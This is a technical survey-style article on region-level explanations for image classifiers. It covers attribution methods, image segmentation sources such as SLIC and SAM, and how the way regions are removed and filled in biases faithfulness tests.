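# Region-based segmentation and explanation of visual evidence in AI systems

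## What a region-level explanation claims

A region-level explanation explains an image model's output in terms of parts of the image. A procedure divides the image into regions, which are sets of pixels treated as single units, and then marks or ranks the regions that led to the output. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that aims to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. Developers use it to debug models and to find cases where they rely on irrelevant cues.

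Most of the methods grew up around image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), and puts out one score for each class it has learned. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, examined had 1,000 classes and had learned them from 1.2 million labelled images. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

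$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Each class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "guitar" has fallen. Some methods explain the raw score and others explain the probability, so they can produce different explanations for the same picture.

An attribution assigns each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to a given output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this formally. The model is a function $F$ of $n$ inputs, and an attribution for the input $x$ is a list of $n$ contributions, measured relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of evidence. A saliency map displays these numbers at their positions in the image, usually as a heatmap. Each map is for one chosen output, so an image with two objects has a different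 map for each.

### One picture, three displays

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog holding a guitar. Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". Suppose someone wants to know why the network gave "Labrador" that probability.

A pixel map would probably show scattered bright points, dense along the outlines of the dog and possibly of the guitar as well. Such maps often separate classes badly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that one popular pixel method produced nearly the same map for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. A blurred heatmap would put a warm patch over the dog, or over the guitar if one asked about the guitar. The patch would fade out with no clear edge, so it would be hard to tell whether it included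 the dog's paw or the strings under it.

A region-level explanation ranks regions of an image that have definite edges and gives each one a weight. It might rank the muzzle first, an ear second and a piece of the chest third. Ribeiro and colleagues produced this kind of explanation with LIME, a method that scores regions by switching them on and off. They used superpixels, which are small patches of adjoining pixels with similar colour or texture. For each of three classes, they kept at most ten superpixels and greyed out the rest of the photograph.

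### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of a class score gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues started with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. Close to a given image, a deep network's score can be approximated by a weighted sum whose weights are the gradients. One backward pass through the network computes them all. The map then shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. It measures sensitivity, meaning which pixels need the least change to move the score most, and this can differ greatly from how much each pixel contributes to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input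 does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input accounts for the whole output.

Integrated gradients, the remedy they proposed, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual image. For pixel value $i$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output minus the baseline output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. For images,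 the usual baseline is all black, where the score is near zero, so the pixel attributions add up to nearly the whole score.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues took a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be added, splits the credit evenly. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Mathematicians have since found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path and the class of admissible methods beforehand. Integrated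 gradients also depends on the baseline. Its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image equals the baseline, so against a black baseline a pure black guitar would receive no attribution, however much the classifier depended on it.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a classifier holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and average over its $Z$ cells to get one weight per map. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

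$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the networks used, the result is a heatmap of 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. The soft edges of a Grad-CAM display come from this stretching, not from uncertainty about where the evidence ends. Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the class, so the display shows only support for it.

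### Necessity, sufficiency and location

Suppose one of these methods marks the dog's head for "Labrador". People can interpret the mark in at least three ways, and the methods themselves rarely specify which one applies. It may mean that the head is necessary, so the output changes without it. It may mean that the head is sufficient, so the head alone produces the same output. Or it may mean that the head is where the Labrador is.

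The first two claims, that a region is sufficient or necessary, concern the model and can be stated exactly. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines $f_S(x)$ as the average output when the pixels in a set $S$ keep their values and reference values replace all the others. The set is sufficient if $f_S(x)$ stays within a small tolerance of the original output $f(x)$. It is necessary if removing it brings the output within that tolerance of $f_\emptyset(x)$, the average output when every pixel is replaced. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use a weaker test, in which a set is necessary if masking it changes the top label and masking any smaller part of it does not. A minimal region whose removal changes the label from "Labrador" to "golden retriever" passes their test, but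 it can fail the stricter one if the "Labrador" score stays well above its level when every pixel is replaced.

A region can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If the head alone and the body alone each restore the label "Labrador", both are sufficient but neither is necessary, because the classifier can use the other. If the classifier needs the head and body together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines both properties by how a fixed, trained model responds to interventions on its input, although its "regions" are ranges of input values rather than parts of a picture. Under such a definition, finding that an ear is necessary describes this classifier rather than dogs.

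Sufficient sets can be very small. Averaged over three classifiers and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler's tool needed about 4% of the image to reproduce the top label. The classifier's confidence can be much lower on these pixels than on the full image. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels got the right label with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. When Kelly and Chockler required a set that was both sufficient and necessary and also matched the original confidence, the average rose to about 53% of the image. Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also change the label. In one example, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", and so was the whole photograph, but adding a few more pixels to the small set (the paper gives 10 in one place and 20 in another) produced "eft", a young newt. A correct claim of sufficiency therefore holds only for the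 exact pixels shown, with everything else masked.

A region's location is a claim about the picture, so one can check it against outlines that people have drawn, without using the model again. Simonyan and colleagues expected their most sensitive pixels to lie on the object. When they turned the maps into boxes for a 2013 localisation contest, they got 46.4% of the test images wrong, a respectable result for a network trained only on labels. The winner, which had trained on object locations, got 29.9% wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a pointing test, which checks whether the highest point of the map falls on the named object and whether the map stays weak for objects that are absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method.

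A map can mark areas outside the object and still accurately reflect what the model used. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also marked the leaf, and Sundararajan and colleagues took this as a case where the surroundings may contribute to the prediction. A map can also fall on the object without explaining the model's answer. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that the classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still fell on the cat. They counted this as robustness, which is correct if the aim is to locate the cat, but the map doesn't help explain why the network answered "airliner".

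### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what the model's output depends on, and its plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language models, that researchers kept conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences.

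Their guidelines apply to images with little change. People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparison with human-drawn labels has the same defect, because it rewards an explanation for showing what the model should have used, whether or not the model used it. The location claim is therefore closer to plausibility, and necessity and sufficiency are the natural tests of faithfulness. A heatmap marks some parts of an image as more important than others, and erasing those parts tests whether the model's output depends on them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of the input image to find which ones the classification depended on.

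Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against using people's task performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagined a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

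The Grad-CAM experiments show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Crowd workers correctly named the object a display was meant to show in 61.23% of cases with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, and in 44.44% with the pixel method it built on. To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the drop in score when they masked patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for the pixel method, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM scored higher than its rivals, but its agreement with the masking results was still weak.

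Masking patches is only a proxy for what goes on in the network, and there is no direct measurement to check it against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with different proxies resting on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all, since a counterexample will always turn up.

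### From pixels to regions

Part of the case for regions is that scores for single pixels are noisy. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that adds up pixel scores within regions. The paper simulates classifiers for images of two pixels. Each classifier's score peaked when both pixels had the value 127 and dropped sharply if either value changed, so the two pixels mattered equally at the peak. Integrated gradients nevertheless gave one of them an attribution of zero in some runs. The path from the baseline passes through inputs far from the peak, where the simulated scores varied at random, and that variation affected the attributions.

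Sums over larger areas were steadier than the scores of individual pixels. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixel scores for "cat" were a mix of positive and negative, but they added up to a positive total in the box around the cat and a negative total in the box around the dog. Summing by region also preserves completeness. If the regions cover the image without overlapping, their totals still sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

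The remaining arguments for using regions concern readers. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that nobody can understand an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight, so an explanation may have to use different units from those the model computes with. Kapishnikov and colleagues cite an earlier report that people understand regions more easily than pixels. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how readable an explanation is, not whether it is correct.

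Regions also restrict what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is spread over the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the label.

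## How an image is cut into regions

In computer vision, segmentation usually means assigning every pixel to a class or an object. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish three types in *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond*. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class label such as "dog", instance segmentation also separates one dog from the next, and panoptic segmentation combines the two. The regions used in an explanation must be small enough to separate the evidence from its surroundings and few enough to score, but they don't need class labels. Explanation methods get these regions from older algorithms that group pixels by colour and position, from large trained segmentation models, or from the activations of the classifier under study.

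### Grouping pixels by colour and position

*Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation* (Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, 2004) treats the image as a graph in which each pixel is linked to its neighbours. Each link has a weight that measures how much its two pixels differ, for example in intensity. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm goes through the links from the smallest weight to the largest. When a link joins two different regions, the algorithm merges them unless it finds evidence of a boundary between them.

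The evidence comes from comparing two quantities. $\text{Dif}(C_1, C_2)$ is the smallest weight on any link between the two regions. $\text{Int}(C)$ is the variation inside a region, measured as the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, which is the lightest set of links that holds the region together. The boundary stays if

$$\text{Dif}(C_1,C_2) > \min\left(\text{Int}(C_1)+\frac{k}{|C_1|},\ \text{Int}(C_2)+\frac{k}{|C_2|}\right)$$

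where $|C|$ is the number of pixels in the region. Because the rule takes the smaller of the two terms, the difference has to stand out against only one of the regions. A smooth wall can stay separate from shaggy fur even if neighbouring hairs differ more from each other than the fur differs from the wall.

The main parameter is $k$, and a larger $k$ gives larger regions. Suppose a patch of wall has 400 pixels and an internal difference of 2, a patch of fur has 100 pixels and an internal difference of 12, and the smallest difference across their border is 5. With $k = 500$ the threshold for merging is 3.25, so the patches stay separate. With $k = 2{,}000$ it is 7, so they merge. Small regions can still stay separate at a large $k$ if they differ enough from their neighbours. The instructions for the published code, in a copy kept by the video-standards group AOMedia, give $k = 500$ as typical.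 They also list settings for blurring the image beforehand and for the smallest region allowed. Felzenszwalb's page for the code, *Graph Based Image Segmentation*, shows examples with $k$ at 500 and 1,000.

Dif depends on a single link, so one faint spot in an outline can be enough to join an object to its background. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher acknowledged this problem but found that Dif worked well in practice. Replacing the minimum with the median would make finding a good segmentation NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. Their method also keeps only the final partition, whereas a binary partition tree records every merge so that an explanation method can choose among them later.

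SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) gives the user more direct control. It places a chosen number of cluster centres on a regular grid and assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats. "Closest" combines the colour difference $d_c$ with the distance in the image $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}$$

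Here $S$ is the spacing of the grid and $m$ is the compactness. Asking for more regions shrinks $S$ and makes each region smaller. Raising $m$ makes the regions more like square tiles, while lowering it lets them follow colour edges and become ragged. Where the colour hardly changes, position determines the boundaries. For example, SLIC cut the open water into a grid in a photograph of a ship from *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024).

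Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in a space of colour and position, and estimates the density of pixels around it. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density, so that the links lead to local peaks. The algorithm cuts every link longer than a maximum distance, and each group of pixels that remains connected is a region. Raising the maximum distance gives fewer and larger regions. So does widening the kernel, the neighbourhood over which quickshift measures density, because small peaks then disappear. The user cannot set the number of regions directly and has to find suitable settings by trial and error.

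Watershed treats the image as a landscape whose height is the strength of the local colour change, so outlines become ridges and areas of uniform colour become valleys. Water rises from a set of markers, and a border forms where the water from two markers meets. Each marker produces one region, so the main parameter is the number of markers. Too many markers split a uniform area into several regions, while an object without its own marker becomes part of a neighbouring region. Some versions add a compactness setting, like the one in SLIC, to make the regions more regular.

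These four algorithms put every pixel in exactly one region without identifying objects, so they can split an object along a strong internal edge or merge it with something else across a weak boundary. Boubekki and colleagues found that Felzenszwalb's method gave a car's door handle its own region.

### Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, learned to outline things from examples. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as promptable, meaning that a user supplies a point, a box or a rough mask, and the model returns a mask (the set of pixels that belong to the indicated thing). Annotators who worked on the early training data outlined objects they could name or describe, but the project didn't collect the names, so SAM's masks come without labels. SAM generated all 1.1 billion masks in the finished dataset, which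 covers 11 million images.

In the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network encodes the image once. A much smaller one then turns each prompt, such as a point, into a mask in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. Since a point on a shirt could refer to the shirt or the person wearing it, SAM returns three masks for a single point, typically the whole, a part and a subpart. It also rates each mask by estimating its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the mask and the true object overlap divided by the total area they cover.

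To segment a whole image without a user, Mintun and colleagues prompted the model with a regular grid of 32 × 32 points and got three masks per point, or 3,072 candidates. They kept masks with an estimated IoU of at least 88% and discarded those whose outline shifted noticeably when the cut-off between object and background moved slightly. They also dropped masks that covered 95% or more of the image. They kept only one of any two masks whose bounding boxes overlapped with an IoU above 0.7. For the training dataset, they also ran the procedure on zoomed-in crops and ended up with about 100 masks per image.

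This procedure can produce masks that overlap and leave gaps. The duplicate filter removes near-copies, but a shirt usually has a much smaller box than the person wearing it, so both masks survive and one lies inside the other. No step requires the masks to cover the whole image, so if all the candidates at some spot fail the filters, that spot belongs to no region. *SAMRefiner* (2025), which presents a method for correcting rough masks, reports that grid prompts split images finely and that the level of detail is hard to control. It also reports that even the mask that best matched an object usually failed to cover all of it. *Learn from Foundation Model* (2024) describes the same excess of masks when SAM 2, the next version, ran on a grid of points to find fruit.

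Most scoring methods assume that each pixel belongs to one region, so somebody has to tidy the output first. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, did this for a version of LIME. They dropped masks smaller than 500 pixels and then computed, for each pair of masks, what share of one lies inside the other:

$$\text{overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

A mask that lies almost entirely inside another becomes its child in a tree. By default, the explanation uses only the masks at the top of the tree, so a person and their shirt form one region. A user who wants more detail can split the most important regions into their children. Leftover pixels go to the nearest region, which closes the gaps but can add a strip of sky to an aeroplane. On the 100 images that Knab and colleagues studied, about 21 regions per image remained.

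SAM's borders match human outlines much better than those from Felzenszwalb's method. On BSDS500, a set of photographs with edges marked by people, Mintun and colleagues measured an edge score (1 is perfect) of 0.768 for SAM and 0.610 for Felzenszwalb's method. SAM had no training on this task. It also drew sensible edges that the annotators had left out, but it can miss fine structures or add small disconnected specks.

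### SAM 2 and SAM 3

SAM 2 (2024) extended the same kind of prompting to video, following a selected object from frame to frame. Each prompt still picked out a single object. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the image. The first SAM had accepted text only as an experiment. With SAM 3, a user can also draw a box around one dog and get masks for all the dogs. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that skill in placing clicks and boxes now matters less, because the result depends on how well the model connects words with visual features.

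SAM 3 separates recognizing whether a phrase applies to an image from locating the objects that match it. One part of the model estimates the probability that the phrase applies anywhere in the image. Another part estimates the probability that each candidate object matches, given that the phrase applies somewhere. Each candidate's final score is the product of these two probabilities. On LVIS, a benchmark with many object categories, SAM 3 scored 48.8 out of 100 without training on that dataset, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system.

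With text prompts, the regions in an explanation would have names, but someone has to choose the names first. Anything not on the list is not segmented, and the masks for "person" and "shirt" still overlap. A region's border can also depend on how people understand the word. Carion and colleagues note that "mirror" may or may not include the frame, so they collected test annotations from three experts. Their model, SAM 3, accepts only simple noun phrases on its own. For longer descriptions, or requests that need reasoning, they combined it with a language model that can process images.

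### Regions from the classifier's own activations

SAM's regions reflect what human annotators regarded as objects, and the classifier may divide the picture differently. Boubekki and colleagues therefore took the regions from the classifier, with a method they call Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS). NAS uses feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, but from several layers. It stretches them to the size of the image, so every pixel $p$ gets a list of activations $u_p^{l}$ from each layer $l$, one from each map. It scales the lists and joins them into one vector:

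$$v_p = \left[\frac{u_p^{l}}{(1+c_l)\,\lVert u_p^{l}\rVert}\right]_{l}$$

where $c_l$ is the number of maps in the layer. The scaling keeps deep layers, which have more maps, from dominating. The k-means algorithm then sorts the pixels into $K$ clusters with similar vectors. The procedure needs no extra training and no labels. A cluster can consist of several separate patches. In a photograph of a monkey, the white tail and the white fur on the back were separate regions of the same cluster.

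The choice of layers matters as much as $K$. With only the shallowest layer, the regions follow colour and brightness edges, much as ordinary superpixels do. Deeper layers give simpler regions that correspond more closely to whole objects or parts. Boubekki and colleagues used a photograph of a person next to a car as an example. The classifier had learned ten classes, none of them "human". With the three deepest of five layers, the person had her own region at $K = 10$ but not at $K = 5$. They concluded that the person is less important than the wheels when the model recognises a car.

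That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Adding shallow layers also isolated the person at $K = 5$, so her absence depends partly on the settings. The k-means algorithm also starts from random positions, and two runs with the same settings divided the car photograph differently. When Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten runs, the borders moved but a common pattern remained. Hierarchical clustering gives the same result every time, but it took 833 milliseconds per image, compared with 14 for k-means. Most importantly, a shared cluster shows that the network represents two patches similarly, but not whether its output depends on either of them.

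They also tested whether the regions fit objects. They averaged saliency maps within each region, drew a box around the strongest area and compared it with a human-drawn box around a bird. This test can only confirm the bird's location. At a strict threshold of 70% IoU, NAS regions raised the success rate of one Grad-CAM variant from 9.9% to 31.0%, while SLIC regions raised it to only 11.0%. They claim a consistent gain across all the saliency methods and networks, but their results show gains in 14 of 15 comparisons and a loss of 8.2 points in the other.

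### The sources compared

| Source | Number of regions | Overlaps and gaps | Computing cost | What the borders follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | Set indirectly through $k$ | None | Very low | Colour changes, relative to local variation |
| SLIC | Chosen by the user | None | Very low | Colour, and a grid where colour is even |
| Quickshift | Set indirectly through kernel and maximum distance | None | Higher than SLIC | Colour and position |
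| Watershed | One per marker | None | Close to SLIC | Ridges of strong colour change |
| SAM with a point grid | About 100 in its training data, about 21 after Knab and colleagues' tidying | Both, until tidied | High | Objects and their parts |
| SAM 3 with phrases | One per matching object | Both possible | Low per image on a powerful GPU | Objects that fit the phrase |
| NAS | At least one per non-empty cluster | None | Moderate | Activations, or image edges with shallow layers |

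The published timings come from different machines and image sizes, so they give only a rough ranking. On 96 × 96 pixel images, Boubekki and colleagues measured 2.3 milliseconds for Felzenszwalb's method, 2.6 for SLIC and between 12 and 27 for NAS with k-means. Only NAS used a graphics processor (GPU). SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre GPU, for an image with more than 100 detected objects. Knab and colleagues timed complete LIME explanations on one machine, which gives a fairer comparison. Explanations took between 1.8 and 3.6 times as long with SAM as with SLIC, depending on the classifier. Quickshift was at least as slow as SAM for three of the four classifiers.

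With the same settings, SLIC or SAM cuts a photograph into the same regions whichever classifier is under study, so researchers can compare two classifiers region by region. NAS cuts the photograph differently for each classifier. It divided the monkey into three regions for one network and six for another, so a difference between their explanations could come from the scores or from how the image was cut.

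## How a region is removed from an image

Once an image has been cut into regions, most explanation methods compare the classifier's output with and without some of them. Software can delete a word from a text, but an image classifier needs a value at every pixel. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the pixel grid, cannot ignore missing pixels. Removing a region therefore means replacing its pixels with others, called the fill-in. Any change in the output then combines the effects of losing the region and adding the fill-in.

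*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes methods that fill the removed region without using the remaining pixels, such as painting it black, from methods that use them, such as inpainting, which continues the picture into the gap.

### Common fill-ins

Black is popular for filling removed regions because inputs near zero contribute little in a simple model. Jain and colleagues object that this reasoning fails when the model adds its own constants, or when only part of the image is black. They also tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel. On their convolutional network, the results were very similar to those for black.

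To remove a region, LIME by default fills it with its own average colour. This can leave much of the evidence in place, since a region of blue sky, for example, stays blue. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this method with several fixed colours, each used for every removed region, and found that the average colour removed less of the evidence. The difference grew with the number of regions, because smaller regions are more uniform in colour.

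Blur has a similar weakness because it only partly removes a region. When Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs, they could still roughly tell what the photographs showed. The convolutional network did make fewer unrelated errors with blur than with fixed colours.

Replacing a region with pixels from another photograph hides the original completely and gives the region natural texture. Blücher and colleagues found that this sharply lowered the probability of the original class, because the borrowed content contradicted the rest of the image. Inpainting avoids this conflict by spreading the surrounding colours inwards or, with generative models, by generating new content that fits the scene.

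### Edited images unlike the training data

Ordinary photographs rarely contain black squares, so when a classifier trained on them processes an image with black squares, its output may be weak evidence about the parts that remain. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They measured it by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer encodes each patch with its position and processes the patches as a set of any size, so it can omit patches without needing anything to replace them.

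When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its label changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was gone, its new labels bore little relation to the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its label after large parts of the image were removed, and when the label changed, the new one tended to be related. In one example, ViT-S changed "flatworm" to "sea slug", while ResNet-50 changed it to "cliff dwelling".

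The problem also arises when the removed area is a meaningful part of the scene. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether a network still identified the same other objects. The convolutional network's list of objects changed more when people were blacked out than the transformer's did when the patches containing them were dropped.

These errors carry over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill-in colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly because patches were dropped instead of filled with a colour, so the agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are correct.

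Convolution makes a fill-in unavoidable, but how badly a network reacts to it depends a good deal on training. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. The one whose training included heavily altered images kept predicting the right class with confidence when average colour covered much of the picture. Jain and colleagues likewise reduced the bias in their ResNet-50 by retraining it on images with half the patches blacked out. But retraining produces a different network, so an explanation of the retrained one may not hold for the original.

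### When the fill-in is evidence for a class

A classifier can reasonably label a picture covered in black squares "crossword puzzle", because the black fill supports that class even though the photograph has nothing to do with crosswords. The problem is worse when the fill supports a class the user cares about.

Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) encountered this problem with breast ultrasound in *LCE*. Their method, the Lesion Concept Explainer, finds regions with a version of SAM adapted to medical images. It then gives each region a Shapley value, which requires the classifier's output with different sets of regions visible. They first blacked out everything outside the visible regions. But benign tumours look much like black blocks in these scans, and the classifier gave a completely black image a 96% probability of being benign. The training data may also contribute, since 437 of the 780 images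 in the public dataset they used are benign, and a classifier trained on it may favour that class when an image contains little information.

Shapley values, like integrated gradients, add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the empty one. Suppose the classifier gives a scan a 90% probability of being benign and gives an all-black image 96%. If removed regions are filled with black, the regions' scores add up to 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06, so the tumour that led to the diagnosis could get a score that is near zero or negative. If the empty image instead got 33%, the scores would add up to 0.57.

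Blacking out regions causes a different error when the scan is malignant. The black image has at most a 4% probability of being malignant, so if a scan is rated 85% malignant, a difference of at least 0.81 is divided among its regions. Healthy tissue can be assigned part of that difference just because covering it adds a dark patch that resembles a benign tumour.

Kong and colleagues replaced the black pixels with random ones whose mean and variance matched the dataset. This removes the dark blocks, but matching two statistics doesn't make a fill-in neutral. In ImageNet experiments by Jain and colleagues, random pixels were no better than black ones. The test that exposed the problem works for any fill-in, and consists of giving the classifier an image made only of that fill-in and looking at the output.

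Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a similar error with brain scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in one scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans even when they didn't black out the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. A vision transformer can therefore still make this error if the software blacks patches out instead of dropping them.

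### The outline of the hole

An object can remain recognizable after all its pixels are replaced, because the filled area can keep the object's shape. If a region follows the outline of a dog exactly, painting it grey leaves a grey silhouette of a dog. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape of the removed pixels leaks enough information to strongly affect the results of removal-based tests.

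Blücher and colleagues compared SAM regions with squares and SLIC superpixels, keeping the number of regions at about 75. They filled the removed regions in three simple ways: with the average colour, with a colour taken from the image, or with pixels from another photograph. With all three, the original class kept a higher probability when the removed regions had SAM's shapes. They attribute this to leakage, meaning that the outline of the hole still shows the shape of the missing object. SAM's main advantage over older segmenters, that its borders follow objects closely, may therefore be a drawback when regions are removed. Square patches leak less, but they cut across objects and mix evidence with background.

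### How much the choice matters

Blücher and colleagues measured these effects with one score. They removed random regions step by step, recorded the probability of the original class and averaged it over the whole process. A high score means that the classifier can still recognise the original image after much of it has gone. They varied the fill-in, the number and shape of the regions, and the model, and calculated how far each choice moved the score:

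| Choice | Typical variation in the score |
|---|---|
| Fill-in | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The choice of fill-in mattered about two and a half times as much as the number of regions, and five times as much as their shape. Simple fill-ins worked better with a few large regions, while inpainting worked better with many small ones, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

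The way a region is removed can also change which explanation method ranks best. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Blücher and colleagues ranked common attribution methods by deletion tests under 40 combinations of fill-in, number of regions and model. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first and 23 when they removed the least important first. Someone promoting a method could therefore pick a combination that favours it. A measure that combined both orders reduced the number of different rankings to 7.

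### Dropping patches and correcting the output

Dropping patches avoids the need to fill in the removed region, but it requires a model that processes an image as a set of patches and the ability to alter the software that runs it. Patches also don't follow the outlines of irregular regions. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that a superpixel touched, so they always removed somewhat more than the superpixel.

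Sridhar and colleagues doubt that making a transformer ignore the removed patches, as Jain and colleagues did, fully eliminates missingness bias. They measured this bias as the difference between the classes a model predicts for intact images and for images with randomly removed patches. On one of their three sets of medical images, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 when the transformer ignored the patches, and 0.097 when the patches were filled with the average colour. However, this measure includes every shift in the predicted classes. When a random mask covers the diseased area, the prediction should shift towards "healthy", so some of the remaining 0.150 may not be bias.

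Their own remedy, MCal, corrects the model's output without changing the image or the model. It multiplies the model's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with values fitted so that the corrected scores for a masked image give the label of the intact image. This reduced the bias on the same images to about 0.009. The fitting takes seconds and requires only the raw scores. However, random masks sometimes cover the tumour itself, and the fitting then pushes the corrected scores towards "tumour" even though the evidence is gone. MCal may therefore remove some of the real effect that an explanation is meant to detect.

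### Generated fill-ins

Generative inpainting seems to fix all three faults, because a well-filled gap looks like part of an ordinary photograph, with no conspicuous colour or outline. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes this case for wildlife images, where masked pictures are too implausible to be much use to specialists.

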